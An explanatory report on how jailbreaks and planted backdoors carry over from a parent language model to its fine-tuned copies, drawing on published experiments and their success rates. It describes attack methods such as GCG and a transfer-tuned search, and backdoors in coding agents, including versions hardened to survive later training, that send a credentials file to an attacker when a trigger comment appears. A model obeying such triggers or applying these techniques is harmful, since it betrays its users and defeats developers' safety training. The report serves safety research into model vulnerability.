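# How attack transfer decays as copies of one mind diverge through experience

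## What does it mean for an attack on one copy to work on another?

Attack transfer is the tendency of an attack made for one system to work on a second system that the attacker never practised on. Researchers studied it first in image classifiers and later in language models, the programs behind chatbots. This report covers the narrower case in which the two systems began as the same system. Software copies perfectly, so an attacker who works out how to manipulate one copy can at first manipulate all of them. The copies then do different jobs, read different things and perhaps go through different training, and some attacks that worked on the original stop working.

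The question applies to language models, which companies copy every day, and to emulated brains, which are hypothetical. All the measurements come from language models. To emulate a person's brain, someone would scan it in enough detail for a computer to run it, and could then run many copies.

### What the copies share, and how they come apart

A language model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that it learns in training and that determine how it responds. Copying the file of weights copies the model. A *copy* is a model or mind that starts with exactly the same internal state as another, and the *parent model* is the model as it was when someone copied it. A model's *context* is the text it has available when it answers, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any notes a program has fetched from a memory store. The context changes with every line of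 a conversation, but the weights normally stay fixed. For an emulated brain, the file would hold the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. Experience changes those connections in a living brain, so the distinction between weights and context would be less clear.

Copies with the same weights can diverge through their contexts alone. One copy spends a month on insurance claims while another tutors chemistry students, each with its own instructions and notes. They behave differently, but clearing both contexts makes them identical again.

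Further training makes a more lasting difference. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights. The changed copy is a *descendant* of the parent model, and two descendants of one parent are *siblings*. Clearing a descendant's context does not restore the parent because the weight changes remain.

Many commercial products are descendants in this sense. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, which came from another developer (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*). Researchers can also create descendants for experiments. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight released chat models separately on each of five datasets (two of general instructions, two of coding tasks and one of mathematics problems),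 producing forty descendants. They call the parents "pretrained", a word that often describes a model that has learned to continue text but not yet to chat or refuse requests. These parents had already been through safety training, so they had refusals for a jailbreak to bypass.

*Drift* is how far a descendant has moved from its parent since copying. One way to measure it is to compare the two models' weights number by number. Another is to compare their *representations*, the patterns of internal activity by which a model encodes an input. This is harder because two models may encode the same thing in different places. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) handles this by comparing how models group prompts. The researchers fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each of two models and recorded the internal activity 80% of the way through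 the network. For each prompt, they listed its neighbours, the 100 other prompts with the most similar activity. Their similarity score is the number of neighbour links that both models share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two models that group the same prompts together score high even if their raw numbers are very different. The score was designed to compare any two models, so it also works for a parent and its descendant. It is 1 at the time of copying and falls as the two models' ways of grouping prompts diverge.

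### Weaknesses that someone planted and weaknesses that nobody did

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a publisher trains an assistant never to reveal how its detective novels end. The assistant refuses when a reader asks for the murderer's name. But when the reader asks for the diary entry the murderer would have written after the last chapter, the assistant writes it and signs it with the murderer's name. The gap is unintentional. The refusal training covered questions about endings but didn't cover diary entries.

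A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the *trigger*. Suppose a supplier trains the same assistant, before handing it to the publisher, to answer in limericks whenever a message mentions puffins, while still answering questions about penguins in ordinary prose. A tester who never mentions puffins will see no limericks and will report that the assistant works well.

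Jailbreaks and backdoors differ in what the attacker needs and in what success on a second model means. An attacker looking for a jailbreak needs a model to search on. The weakness is a by-product of training, and models with no common ancestor may well share it, since their developers trained them on similar text to refuse similar things. An attacker using a backdoor must have had access to the weights before the model was copied, but already knows the trigger and doesn't need to search. There is no reason to expect an unrelated model to respond to the word "puffin" with limericks, so if a descendant does, it almost certainly inherited the behaviour from the parent.

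An attacker who plants a backdoor can also strengthen it before releasing the model, and Zhan and colleagues showed that this can help it better withstand the training a later developer applies. No one strengthens the gap in the publisher's refusal training this way, so a jailbreaker can only choose, from the attacks the gap allows, those most likely to transfer.

### Three routes from one model to another

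An attack developed on a parent model can also work on its descendants. The attacker downloads a public model, develops attacks on it at leisure, and sends them to a product that a company has fine-tuned from that model. In the version that Tan and colleagues study, the attacker knows which parent the product came from but cannot send the product any trial messages before the attack.

An attack can also transfer between siblings, when the attacker has access to one descendant and targets another. The parent may be on a server that outsiders can't reach. Both siblings have changed since they were copied, so they are usually farther apart than either is from the parent. If each has moved a distance *d* in its weights, they can be up to 2*d* apart, or about 1.4*d* if they moved in unrelated directions, at right angles to each other. Siblings that went through similar training may have moved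 the same way and ended up closer to each other than to the parent. Tan and colleagues tested transfer between the five descendants of Llama 2 7B Chat by developing attacks on each and trying them on the others.

Transfer between unrelated models matters here mainly as a control. Some jailbreaks work on nearly every model, and a researcher who tests only related models will wrongly attribute those successes to shared origin. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) tested transfer with GCG, an automated search that adjusts a string of text added to a request until the model is likely to comply. GCG attacks developed on Meta's Llama 3 8B succeeded 70% of the time on that model and 72% of the time on Alibaba's unrelated Qwen 2.5 7B. A 70% success rate on a descendant of Llama 3 would therefore not have been evidence of inheritance. The control needs more than one unrelated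 model, because the same attacks succeeded only 29% of the time on Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini.

The same experiments included three true descendants of Llama 3 8B, all retrained specifically to resist attacks. GCG succeeded on them 0%, 7% and 0% of the time, so a close relative can be much safer than an unrelated model if it has been trained against such attacks. These results are weak evidence about copies that diverge only through ordinary experience, because that experience doesn't specifically train them to resist attacks.

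The contribution of shared origin is the success rate on a descendant of attacks developed on its own parent, minus the success rate on that descendant of attacks developed on unrelated models. Tan and colleagues made this comparison across their model families and found that attacks developed on the descendant's own parent usually worked best.

### Counting successes

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the behaviour the attacker wants. For jailbreaks, researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer counts as complying. The number of attempts also matters, because a model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply the tenth. Angell and colleagues collected ten answers to every prompt and recorded both the average score, which they call the strength of the jailbreak, and the maximum, which they call its success. A descendant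 that usually resists an attack can therefore have a low average but a high maximum.

A fair count of transfers also requires checking how the model behaves without an attack. For backdoors, Zhan and colleagues report a false triggering rate, the share of clean inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. The equivalent for jailbreaks is to send the forbidden request plainly. If fine-tuning has made a descendant answer harmful questions from anybody, a parent's jailbreak will appear to transfer even though the descendant would have answered without it. Tan and colleagues ran this check and found that both parents and descendants refused nearly every plain request.

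Now for two models at once. Number the attacks from 1 to *N*, and let $P_i$ be 1 if attack *i* succeeds on the parent and 0 if it fails, with $D_i$ the same for the descendant. The *transfer success rate*, in the form that Tan and colleagues use, is the share of all attacks that succeed on both. *Retention* is the attack's success rate on the descendant divided by its success rate on the parent:

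$$\text{transfer success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i D_i \qquad\qquad \text{retention} = \frac{\sum_i D_i}{\sum_i P_i}$$

Suppose an attacker develops 100 attacks on the parent. Fifty work on the parent, and 20 of those also work on the descendant. The 50 that fail on the parent also fail on the descendant. The transfer success rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, while retention is 20 out of 50, or 40%. A reader who confuses these measures will be off by a factor of two.

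The transfer success rate depends on how well the attack worked on the parent. Suppose one method succeeds on the parent in 90 out of 100 attempts and 30 of those successes carry over to the descendant, while another succeeds in only 30 out of 100 and all 30 carry over. Both have a transfer success rate of 30%, even though the first method lost two thirds of its successes and the second lost none. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes this kind of measure for that reason, in the setting of attacks on classifiers. It instead defines transfer as the probability that an attack works on the target model, given that it worked on the source model.

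In the worked example, the conditional probability and retention are both 40%. They differ when some attacks fail on the parent but work on the descendant. If 10 of the 50 failures did so, the descendant's attack success rate would be 30% and retention would be 60%, even though only 40% of the parent's weaknesses had survived. Retention can even exceed 100%. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors, planted during a model's initial training on raw text, that seldom fired at first because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in deployment. The backdoors emerged once later training taught that format. In a case like that, raw success rates are more useful than retention, because dividing by the parent's small success rate gives a large number with little meaning.

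The denominator of a transfer metric, not its name, shows which quantity a paper reports. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) describes its transferability rate as the proportion of successful jailbreaks that transfer, which sounds like the conditional probability. But its formula counts joint successes and averages them over a set of prompts, so the result is the conditional probability only if that set excludes prompts that failed on the first model.

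### Carried over, or made to measure

The transfer success rate and retention don't distinguish a descendant that has become harder to attack from one that has only become different. Telling them apart requires attacking the descendant directly. In the example with 20 carried-over successes, retention is 40% however well a direct attack does. Suppose an attacker with full access to the descendant, using the same method, gets 80 successes out of 100. The carried-over attack then does a quarter as well as the direct one, and the descendant is less vulnerable to the old attack but still easy to attack with a new one. If the direct attacker gets only 25 successes, the carried-over attack does 80% as well, and the descendant is hard to attack even directly.

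| Figure | In the example | Result | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on the parent | 50 of 100 | 50% | How good is the attack where the attacker made it? |
| Transfer success rate | 20 of 100 | 20% | How often does an attack made on the parent work on both models? |
| Retention | 20 against 50 | 40% | How much of the attack's force is left after the models diverge? |
| Carried-over against direct | 20 against 80 | 25% | How much does the attacker lose by not having the descendant? |

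Comparing a transferred attack with one developed directly on the target shows the effect of access only if both use the same method. Tan and colleagues found that GCG developed on the parent did worse than GCG developed on the descendants in all eight model families. They also built an attack tuned specifically to transfer, and it beat the direct version of GCG in all eight. Comparing those two attacks would suggest that lacking access to the target is an advantage, but the difference comes from the quality of the attack.

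### Does protection grow with drift?

Protection is the amount by which retention has fallen, which is 60% in the worked example. The main question is whether protection keeps growing as a descendant drifts further from its parent or levels off, and if so, at what value.

We have no particular reason to expect retention to fall to zero. If an attack works on half of all unrelated chatbots, it will probably keep working on roughly half of a parent's remote descendants. The natural floor is the success rate on unrelated models, and a copy that reaches it is, for the attacker's purposes, no different from one of them. The more worrying possibility is that the curve flattens out above that floor because all the copies share some structure that further experience doesn't change. The backdoor experiments of Zhan and colleagues show at least a hint of flattening, since success dropped steeply during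 the first stage of further training and then barely moved during the next.

The average transfer success rate also doesn't show how the surviving weaknesses are spread among the copies. Suppose each of a thousand descendants is vulnerable to 20 of 100 attacks, so the average is 20%. If the 20 vary independently between descendants, a typical attack works on about 200 of them. If all the descendants share the same 20, any one of those attacks works on all thousand.

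## How often does a jailbreak found on the parent work on its descendants?

Ordinary automated attacks that succeed on a parent model also succeed on a lightly fine-tuned descendant about half the time, and attacks selected for their ability to transfer succeed about 80% of the time. Both estimates come from the forty descendants that Tan and colleagues trained, and they depend heavily on the attack and on how closely the two models are related.

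The eight parents were the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, Google's Gemma 7B, DeepSeek 7B and Baichuan2 7B. (7B means 7 billion weights.) The researchers took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list, searched for a jailbreak for each request on each parent, and sent the resulting prompts unchanged to that parent's five descendants. The fine-tuning was light, with each descendant going once through a dataset of 8,000 to 80,000 examples, which took about 45 minutes on eight graphics processors for a 7B model.

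A version of Llama 2 13B with grading instructions judged whether each answer did what the request asked. To check it, two people read 50 answers it had counted as successes, all from one descendant of Llama 2 7B. They found specific harmful content in 37. The other 13 were vague or obscured by role-play, and none was gibberish. Stricter judging would therefore give lower success rates, but probably for parents and descendants alike, so the ratios between their rates would change less than the rates themselves.

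### Attacks made on the parent and attacks made on the descendant

The table gives success rates in per cent on the 100 AdvBench requests. The figures for descendants are averages over all five. GCG is the automated search described earlier, and PGP is the attack that Tan and colleagues tuned for transfer.

| Parent | GCG on the parent | GCG made on the descendants | GCG carried over | PGP on the parent | PGP carried over |
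|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45 | 47.4 | 24.4 | 87 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24 | 29.6 | 9.4 | 82 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34 | 34.8 | 12.4 | 96 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43 | 43.8 | 17.2 | 100 | 89.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 48 | 48.4 | 17.8 | 92 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54 | 59.0 | 30.0 | 100 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64 | 65.0 | 24.4 | 100 | 67.2 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 72 | 70.2 | 39.6 | 99 | 85.6 |

GCG attacks found on the parent worked on its descendants 0.32 to 0.56 times as often as GCG attacks run directly on the descendants. The ratio was lowest for Llama 2 13B (9.4% against 29.6%) and highest for Baichuan2 (39.6% against 70.2%). The ratios were similar on two other lists of harmful requests, between 0.30 and 0.60.

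AutoDAN, a method that evolves readable prompts by mutating candidates and keeping the best, carried over somewhat better. Its ratios run from 0.39 for Llama 2 7B (6.2% against 15.8%) to 0.79 for DeepSeek (78.6% against 100%). The DeepSeek ratio may be due more to DeepSeek than to AutoDAN. If a method breaks a model every time, most of its prompts probably succeed by a wide margin, and a little fine-tuning won't stop them from working.

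Tan and colleagues list the direct attacks under "transfer success rate" without explaining how they scored them. The descendant was probably both source and target, which would make the figure a plain attack success rate. The results support this, since direct attacks with GCG and AutoDAN each succeed almost exactly as often on descendants as on parents. If the researchers had counted a direct attack only when it also worked on the parent, the rates would almost certainly have been well below the parents' own.

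Fine-tuning protected these descendants only against attackers who lacked their weights. An attacker with the descendant's weights does as well as one who attacks the parent, but an attacker with only the parent's weights loses between 44% and 68% of GCG's successes.

The true loss is probably a little smaller, because the transfer success rate leaves out prompts that failed on the parent but work on the descendant, which an attacker could also use.

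### When the attacker selects for transfer

Probe-Guided Projection (PGP) relies on the fact that anyone can fine-tune a public model. The attacker fine-tunes a few descendants of the parent, checks which jailbreaks still work on them, and steers the search towards prompts that produce internal activity in the parent similar to that of the surviving jailbreaks. None of this uses the target model. When Tan and colleagues attacked one of a parent's five descendants, they practised only on the other four.

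The transferred PGP attack then succeeded on 62.6% to 89.0% of requests. Dividing these rates by PGP's success rates on the parents gives ratios from 0.67 for Gemma to 0.89 for DeepSeek, which are approximate because each target had its own set of prompts. The same calculation for GCG gives 0.36 to 0.56. On the two other request lists, PGP's transfer success rates range from 54% to 93%.

This makes it hard to put a single number on the protection that divergence gives. Gemma's descendants escaped 62% of the GCG attacks that worked on Gemma, but the same descendants escaped 33% of the PGP attacks that did. Measuring with an ordinary attack therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who prepares for divergence, and someone will probably find a better way to prepare than PGP.

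Part of PGP's advantage comes from being a much stronger jailbreak to begin with, as its success rates on the parents show. When Tan and colleagues raised the weight that the search gives to transfer, as opposed to success on the parent, from 0.2 to 0.8, the transfer rate on one descendant rose from 56% to 66%. That gain is small compared with the 45-point gap between PGP and GCG on the descendants of Llama 2 7B. They also ran PGP's objective with a gradient-based search like GCG's, and it reached 52% to 65% on those descendants, compared with 21% to 27% for GCG prompts carried over from the parent.

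The attack doesn't seem to depend much on having practice models that are unrealistically similar to the target, a possible concern because the same team trained them all with the same settings. With a single practice model, it still transferred to a descendant of Llama 2 7B 59% of the time, compared with 67% for three. The attacker also didn't need to guess the target's job. Against a descendant trained on coding tasks, the attack worked 72% of the time when the practice models included a coder and 76% when they didn't. When the researchers changed the prompt format used to fine-tune the target, the rate went from 69% to 73%. Descendants trained for far longer, or on much stranger material, might resist the attack better than these did.

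PGP's average rose further, from 69.6% to 79.4%, when the attacker could send trial messages to Llama 2 7B's descendants and read the answers. Tan and colleagues give no figure for PGP with full access to a descendant's weights. GCG and AutoDAN do about as well on descendants as on parents when run directly, so PGP probably would too, which would put it between 82% and 100%.

### Does it have to be the right parent?

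An attacker who doesn't know which parent a product came from can often still succeed with PGP. Tan and colleagues developed PGP prompts on each parent and tried them on descendants of all the others, and many of these mismatched pairs had success rates above 60%. Matched pairs on the same targets ranged from 62% to 83%, so shared origin adds at most about 20 points over those mismatched pairs, and often much less. Prompts from Qwen 7B even worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. But the choice of source mattered, since prompts from Llama 2 13B averaged only about 37% on other models' descendants.

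GCG seems to depend far more on ancestry, at least in this experiment. One version of it developed prompts on two models at once, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, which is built on Llama 2. Those prompts succeeded on 40.2% of requests to Llama 2 7B's descendants, compared with 24.4% for GCG prompts developed on the parent alone. They succeeded on only 0.6% of requests to descendants of Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained separately. The rate was 1.4% for Llama 3 8B's descendants, and the highest rate outside the Llama 2 7B line was 21.8%.

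That is hard to reconcile with the earlier test in which GCG prompts from Llama 3 worked 72% of the time on an unrelated Qwen model. GCG's transfer between unrelated models evidently varies a lot with the set-up, so researchers need to test an unrelated model as a control in the same experiment as the descendants.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, isolated the effect of ancestry much more cleanly, using small models and a fixed set of prompts not tuned to any of them. Pretraining is the long first stage of training on raw text, and it begins from random weights. The researchers used 75 pretrained models with a billion weights each, covering 25 collections of text with three random starts for each. They gave every model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 75 pairs of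 siblings. Each of the 150 resulting models answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers measured how closely models' results correlated across prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same prompts break both models to the same degree.

| What the two models share | Correlation | How often one model's most effective prompts break the other, relative to the first |
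|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained parent | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| The same text, but a separate pretraining run | 0.811 | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 |

The most effective prompts in the last column are the 10% that broke the first model most often. They broke its sibling almost exactly as often, and a model from a different pretraining run 93% as often. Shared ancestry therefore adds only about six points to the transfer of strong, general-purpose jailbreaks.

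Ancestry has a much larger effect on which attacks work best. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on its sibling 67% of the time, but on a model from a separate pretraining run only 27% of the time. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the general strength of each template and the general difficulty of each request, the gap in correlation between sibling pairs and pairs from separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The remainder reflects how a particular template combines with a particular request, which is where siblings resemble each other most. An attacker who needs any working jailbreak will find one on any model, but an attack tuned to one model will probably carry over mainly to its relatives.

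The researchers also repeated one pretraining run on their own machines, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The rerun was barely more similar to the original than a model trained from a different random start. Small numerical differences between hardware and software apparently grow during training until they change which jailbreaks work. Two models trained the same way therefore don't count as copies here unless they share the finished weights.

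These siblings saw the same examples in a different order, so they had diverged about as little as two separately trained models can. The siblings that Tan and colleagues compared had learned different tasks, such as mathematics and coding. PGP prompts developed on one of them worked on all the others at a rate the researchers call "moderate but consistent".

### Relatives in name only

In recent transfer tests, the newest and largest models mostly share a brand with the attacked model but not its weights. *JailBound* (2026) developed jailbreaks on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B and tried them on other models. The average transfer rate was 35.5% to 56.5% on five other sizes of Qwen2.5, 37.9% to 60.6% on the later Qwen3.5 models, and 24.0% to 50.2% on four Llama models. A 14B model and a 7B model can't be copies of each other because they have different numbers of weights. The Qwen models' advantage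 over Llama is modest.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found a sharper drop between brands. Prompt injection hides an instruction in material that an AI system reads while doing a task, such as a web page, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. GCG strings that were each developed for a single task on Qwen3 4B succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on Qwen3 32B and 24.4% on the 235B version. Strings developed to work across many tasks again did worse on the source model, at 47.5%, but better on the other two, at 36.0% and 29.6%.

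On GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both kinds of string succeeded less than 2% of the time. We can't attribute all of that drop to ancestry, because commercial models have been trained extensively against this sort of attack, and a descendant of Qwen3 4B with the same training might resist equally well.

### Other ways of changing a copy

Most of the descendants that Tan and colleagues tested went through ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Many companies instead use LoRA, which freezes the parent's weights and trains a small set of additional numbers, here about 0.06% as many as the parent has. PGP succeeded on 66% to 85% of requests to LoRA descendants, compared with 62% to 83% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Its success rate was higher for LoRA descendants in seven of the eight families and equal in the eighth, with an average difference of two percentage points.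 This is what one would expect if a smaller change to the model preserves more of its weaknesses, but a two-point difference on 100 requests is weak evidence.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) protected descendants more. It trains a model to give answers that score highly with a second model, which has learned human preferences. When Tan and colleagues applied RLHF on top of ordinary fine-tuning, PGP's success rate fell in all eight families, by 5 to 13 percentage points (8 on average), to between 54% and 76%. The experiment can't show whether the preferences helped or whether any extra training would have done the same.

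Compressing a copy made little difference to PGP's rate. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Two versions of this compression changed the rate by at most six points in either direction.

Some companies also merge several descendants of one parent into a new model by combining their weights. According to *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), merged models from the same pretrained parent share jailbreak weaknesses even when developers had safety-trained every model that went into the merge. A single jailbreak string developed for one family of merged models transferred well within that family and much less well to families with a different parent.

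In *Snare* (2026), by contrast, GCG-style strings that worked well on three base models had a success rate of zero on LoRA versions of the same models. Those adapters were part of a defence against such strings, whereas Tan and colleagues trained theirs on general instructions. Adapters are tiny in both cases, so the content of the training matters more than the number of changed weights in how much protection a copy gains.

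Model size is the hardest variable to judge. PGP's success rate averaged 69.6% on descendants of Llama 2 7B, 62.6% for 13B and 59.2% for 70B, and it fell from 75.8% for Llama 3 8B to 54.8% for Llama 3 70B. This suggests that larger descendants inherit less. But Tan and colleagues don't give PGP's success rate on the 70B parents. Those parents may be harder to jailbreak, in which case their descendants could have inherited just as large a share of fewer weaknesses. The 70B descendants were also all LoRA models, because full fine-tuning at that size is expensive, and the researchers list this as a limitation. LoRA descendants were slightly easier to attack at the smaller sizes, so a fully fine-tuned 70B descendant might well be safer than these figures suggest.

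### Why image attacks transferred so badly

The study of attacks on fine-tuned models began with image classifiers. An attacker alters a picture slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Tan and colleagues credit a 2020 study by Yinghua Zhang and colleagues with first showing that pictures altered to fool a pretrained classifier fool its fine-tuned descendants more often than pictures altered to fool other models do. Later researchers found a similar pattern in text classifiers.

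However, the methods that exploit this in image classifiers don't carry over to chatbots. One method concentrates the attack on the parts of the network that fine-tuning leaves almost unchanged. When Tan and colleagues adapted it to text, it succeeded on 1.8% to 11.0% of requests, worse than plain GCG in every family. In their descendants of Llama 2 7B, they found no layers that fine-tuning had consistently left almost unchanged.

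In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 vision-language models, which are chatbots that accept images. Each has a vision component that processes the picture, a language model that writes the answer, and a connector that passes information from one to the other. The researchers searched for images that would make a model comply with harmful requests, and they always found one that worked on the model under attack. These images had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same vision component or the same language model. Images developed against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

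They found that image jailbreaks transferred only between near-identical models. Four models began with the same components and the same connector, and three of them then trained on extra data. An image developed on the model without the extra data scored about 87.5% for harmfulness on that model, as judged by Claude 3 Opus. It raised the score on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Measured from that 15% baseline, roughly 35% to 60% of the effect survived, close to what GCG retained in text.

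Further training of a single model removed most of the attack's effect. The researchers developed an image on a model after one pass through its training data and tried it on later versions of the same model. After three passes, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% with no attack, and only around a sixth of the effect was left.

Image jailbreaks did not transfer at all between two models that started with identical components but were trained in a different order. In one, the language model and the connector that feeds it visual information were trained together from the start. In the other, the connector was trained alone first, and then both were trained together. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that whether an image jailbreak transfers depends on how visual information enters the language model, and text jailbreaks don't pass through a connector.

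Image attacks also search a much larger space than text attacks. GCG chooses 20 word-fragments from a vocabulary of at most about 160,000, which gives roughly 10^100 possible strings. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, allows nearly 10^2,000,000 possibilities. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that, with so much freedom, a search can almost always find an image that exploits some peculiarity of the model it is attacking, and nothing pushes it towards a weakness that other models share. This would explain why breaking eight models together took them no longer than breaking one.

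The two studies also compared different kinds of relatives. Most of Schaeffer and colleagues' models shared a part or two but had gone through their image training separately, so they were closer to unrelated models than to copies. Even the later versions of a single model had received up to twice as much additional image training as the version under attack. Tan and colleagues' descendants had one short pass of extra training on top of a finished chatbot. The results conflict only for unrelated models, where text prompts from PGP often transferred more than 60% of the time and images hardly transferred at all.

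When the models were closely related, developing the attack against several of them helped in both settings. Schaeffer and colleagues developed images against eight near-copies of a target, and the images worked almost as well on the target as on those eight. Images still failed on the target with the separately trained connector.

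## Do planted backdoors survive the training a copy receives later?

Ordinary further training usually removes most of a simple backdoor, but not all of it. An attacker who designs the backdoor to survive that training can preserve much more of it, and in some small models all of it.

A backdoor tests inheritance more cleanly than a jailbreak does. Whoever plants it knows the trigger, so the result doesn't depend on how well someone searched for a working input. They can also measure how often the trigger works before the copies diverge, and if that rate is 100%, the attack success rate on a descendant equals retention. Later training normally contains no examples of the trigger, so any loss is a side effect of learning something else. A copy that diverges through ordinary experience would lose a weakness in the same way.

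Transfer to an unrelated model should be close to zero, since that model has no reason to respond to the trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this by sending prompts with the trigger to models that had gone through the same training without the planted material. Those models never produced the attacker's command.

A backdoor ties one response to one pattern, whereas a gap in refusal training can let through many different inputs, so how long a backdoor lasts is at best a rough guide to how long an unplanted weakness would last.

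### Backdoors in software agents

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The models served as software-engineering agents, which are language models that read code, run commands and try to fix bugs on their own. When first planted, the backdoor made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker every time a certain comment appeared in the code or the task description.

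They then trained the model further, as an unsuspecting developer who had downloaded it might. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 transcripts of an agent successfully fixing a bug, none of which contained the trigger. This took 3,000 updates (adjustments of the weights) with eight transcripts each, so the model saw each transcript about five times. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the agent scored highest for fixing a bug and got partial credit for a repair that resembled the correct one.

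The table gives the percentage of 100 test cases in which the agent sent the file. The "prepared" backdoor is a version that the attacker strengthened before release.

| Model | Backdoor | Trigger at a random point: after fine-tuning | then after reinforcement learning | Trigger at the earliest point: after fine-tuning | then after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Simple | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
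| 3B | Prepared | 21 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | Simple | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 7B | Prepared | 74 | 76 | 34 | 42 |
| 30B | Simple | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 30B | Prepared | 37 | 36 | 34 | 33 |

Fine-tuning removed 80% to 93% of the simple backdoor's success, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Each figure comes from 100 cases, so a true rate of 7% could easily produce anything from 2 to 12 successes, and the small changes during reinforcement learning are weak evidence of a real effect. Even the rise from 6% to 12% on the 30B model may be chance, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether such increases would recur.

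The reinforcement learning probably changed the weights much less than the fine-tuning did. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was a hundred times lower, and it made a twentieth as many updates. A longer round or a higher learning rate might have removed more of the backdoors, so this result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning generally preserves them. However, Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Boisvert and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning improved agents' work on other tasks and left attack success essentially unchanged.

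In the 7B model with the simple backdoor, another 3,100 fine-tuning updates on the same transcripts lowered the success rate only from 20% to 17%. Two further runs continued from a point near the end of that training. One used the old transcripts, and success stayed at 16%. The other used 4,871 transcripts that the model had never seen, and success fell to 2%.

On the old transcripts alone, the backdoor seems to have reached a floor at about one case in six. The results with fresh transcripts suggest that the decline had stalled because the model was no longer learning anything new. The comparison is imperfect, because the new transcripts recorded failed attempts at fixing bugs and training on them lasted about four times as long. Still, it is a reason to doubt that protection has leveled off when the floor was found by repeating the same training data.

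The trigger's position also mattered. In the 7B model, the simple backdoor fired in 20% of cases when the comment appeared at a random point in the agent's work and in 2% when it appeared at the first opportunity. One possible reason is that the researchers had planted the backdoor with the comment at random points, so the model had seen few early comments. A tester who tried only the early position would have concluded that fine-tuning had almost removed the backdoor.

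However, an earlier version of the experiment, in which the sets of transcripts for planting, testing and later training partly overlapped, gave the opposite result. After fine-tuning, the simple 7B backdoor fired in 40% of cases with the trigger at a random point and in 51% with the trigger at the earliest point. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 44% and 70%. Survival in the 3B model was also higher, at 49% instead of 8%.

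The sets had very few complete transcripts in common (the planting set shared two with the developer's), so it isn't clear that the overlap caused all of this. The lower figures come from the stricter test and are the better estimate for an attacker who has none of the developer's data. But much training data is public, so real attackers may be closer to the higher figures. The 3B result changed sixfold when researchers divided the data differently, so a single retention figure is weak evidence of how well a backdoor survives.

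The simple backdoor lost more of its success than the GCG jailbreaks did in Tan and colleagues' experiments. But Tan and colleagues trained their descendants much more lightly, so this doesn't show that planted weaknesses are more fragile.

### When the attacker plans for the later training

A simple backdoor survives later training by accident, since the attacker did nothing to protect it. To make the prepared version, Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored model further before handing it over. This strengthened the link between trigger and response and made the backdoor more compatible with the training they expected the developer to do, so each ordinary update was less likely to weaken it. They assumed the attacker knew what kind of work the agent would do but had none of the developer's transcripts.

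Preparation multiplied survival after fine-tuning by 2.6 on the 3B model, 3.7 on the 7B model and 5.3 on the 30B model. The 7B result is the most alarming, at 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, but on the other two models the prepared backdoor still lost most of its success.

In a separate set of trials, which used the overlapping data, Zhan and colleagues built variants of a backdoored model that differed mainly in how strongly the trigger predicted the response at release. After the same fine-tuning, the variants with the weakest link between trigger and response fired in 23% of cases, and those with the strongest in up to 95%. An ordinary test of whether the backdoor worked at release did not reveal this difference, because a backdoor can succeed every time and still be easy to erase.

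Preparing the model and planting the backdoor both had side effects that a careful developer might notice. When the attacker released the prepared 7B model, it sent the file in about 5% of cases without the trigger, although the researchers saw no cases of this during the later reinforcement learning. Planting the backdoor in the 30B model cut the number of bugs it could fix on a standard test from 101 out of 300 to 20. A developer who compared the model with its published scores would see that something was wrong. The 30B results therefore come from a damaged parent, and a backdoor that did less damage might survive better or worse.

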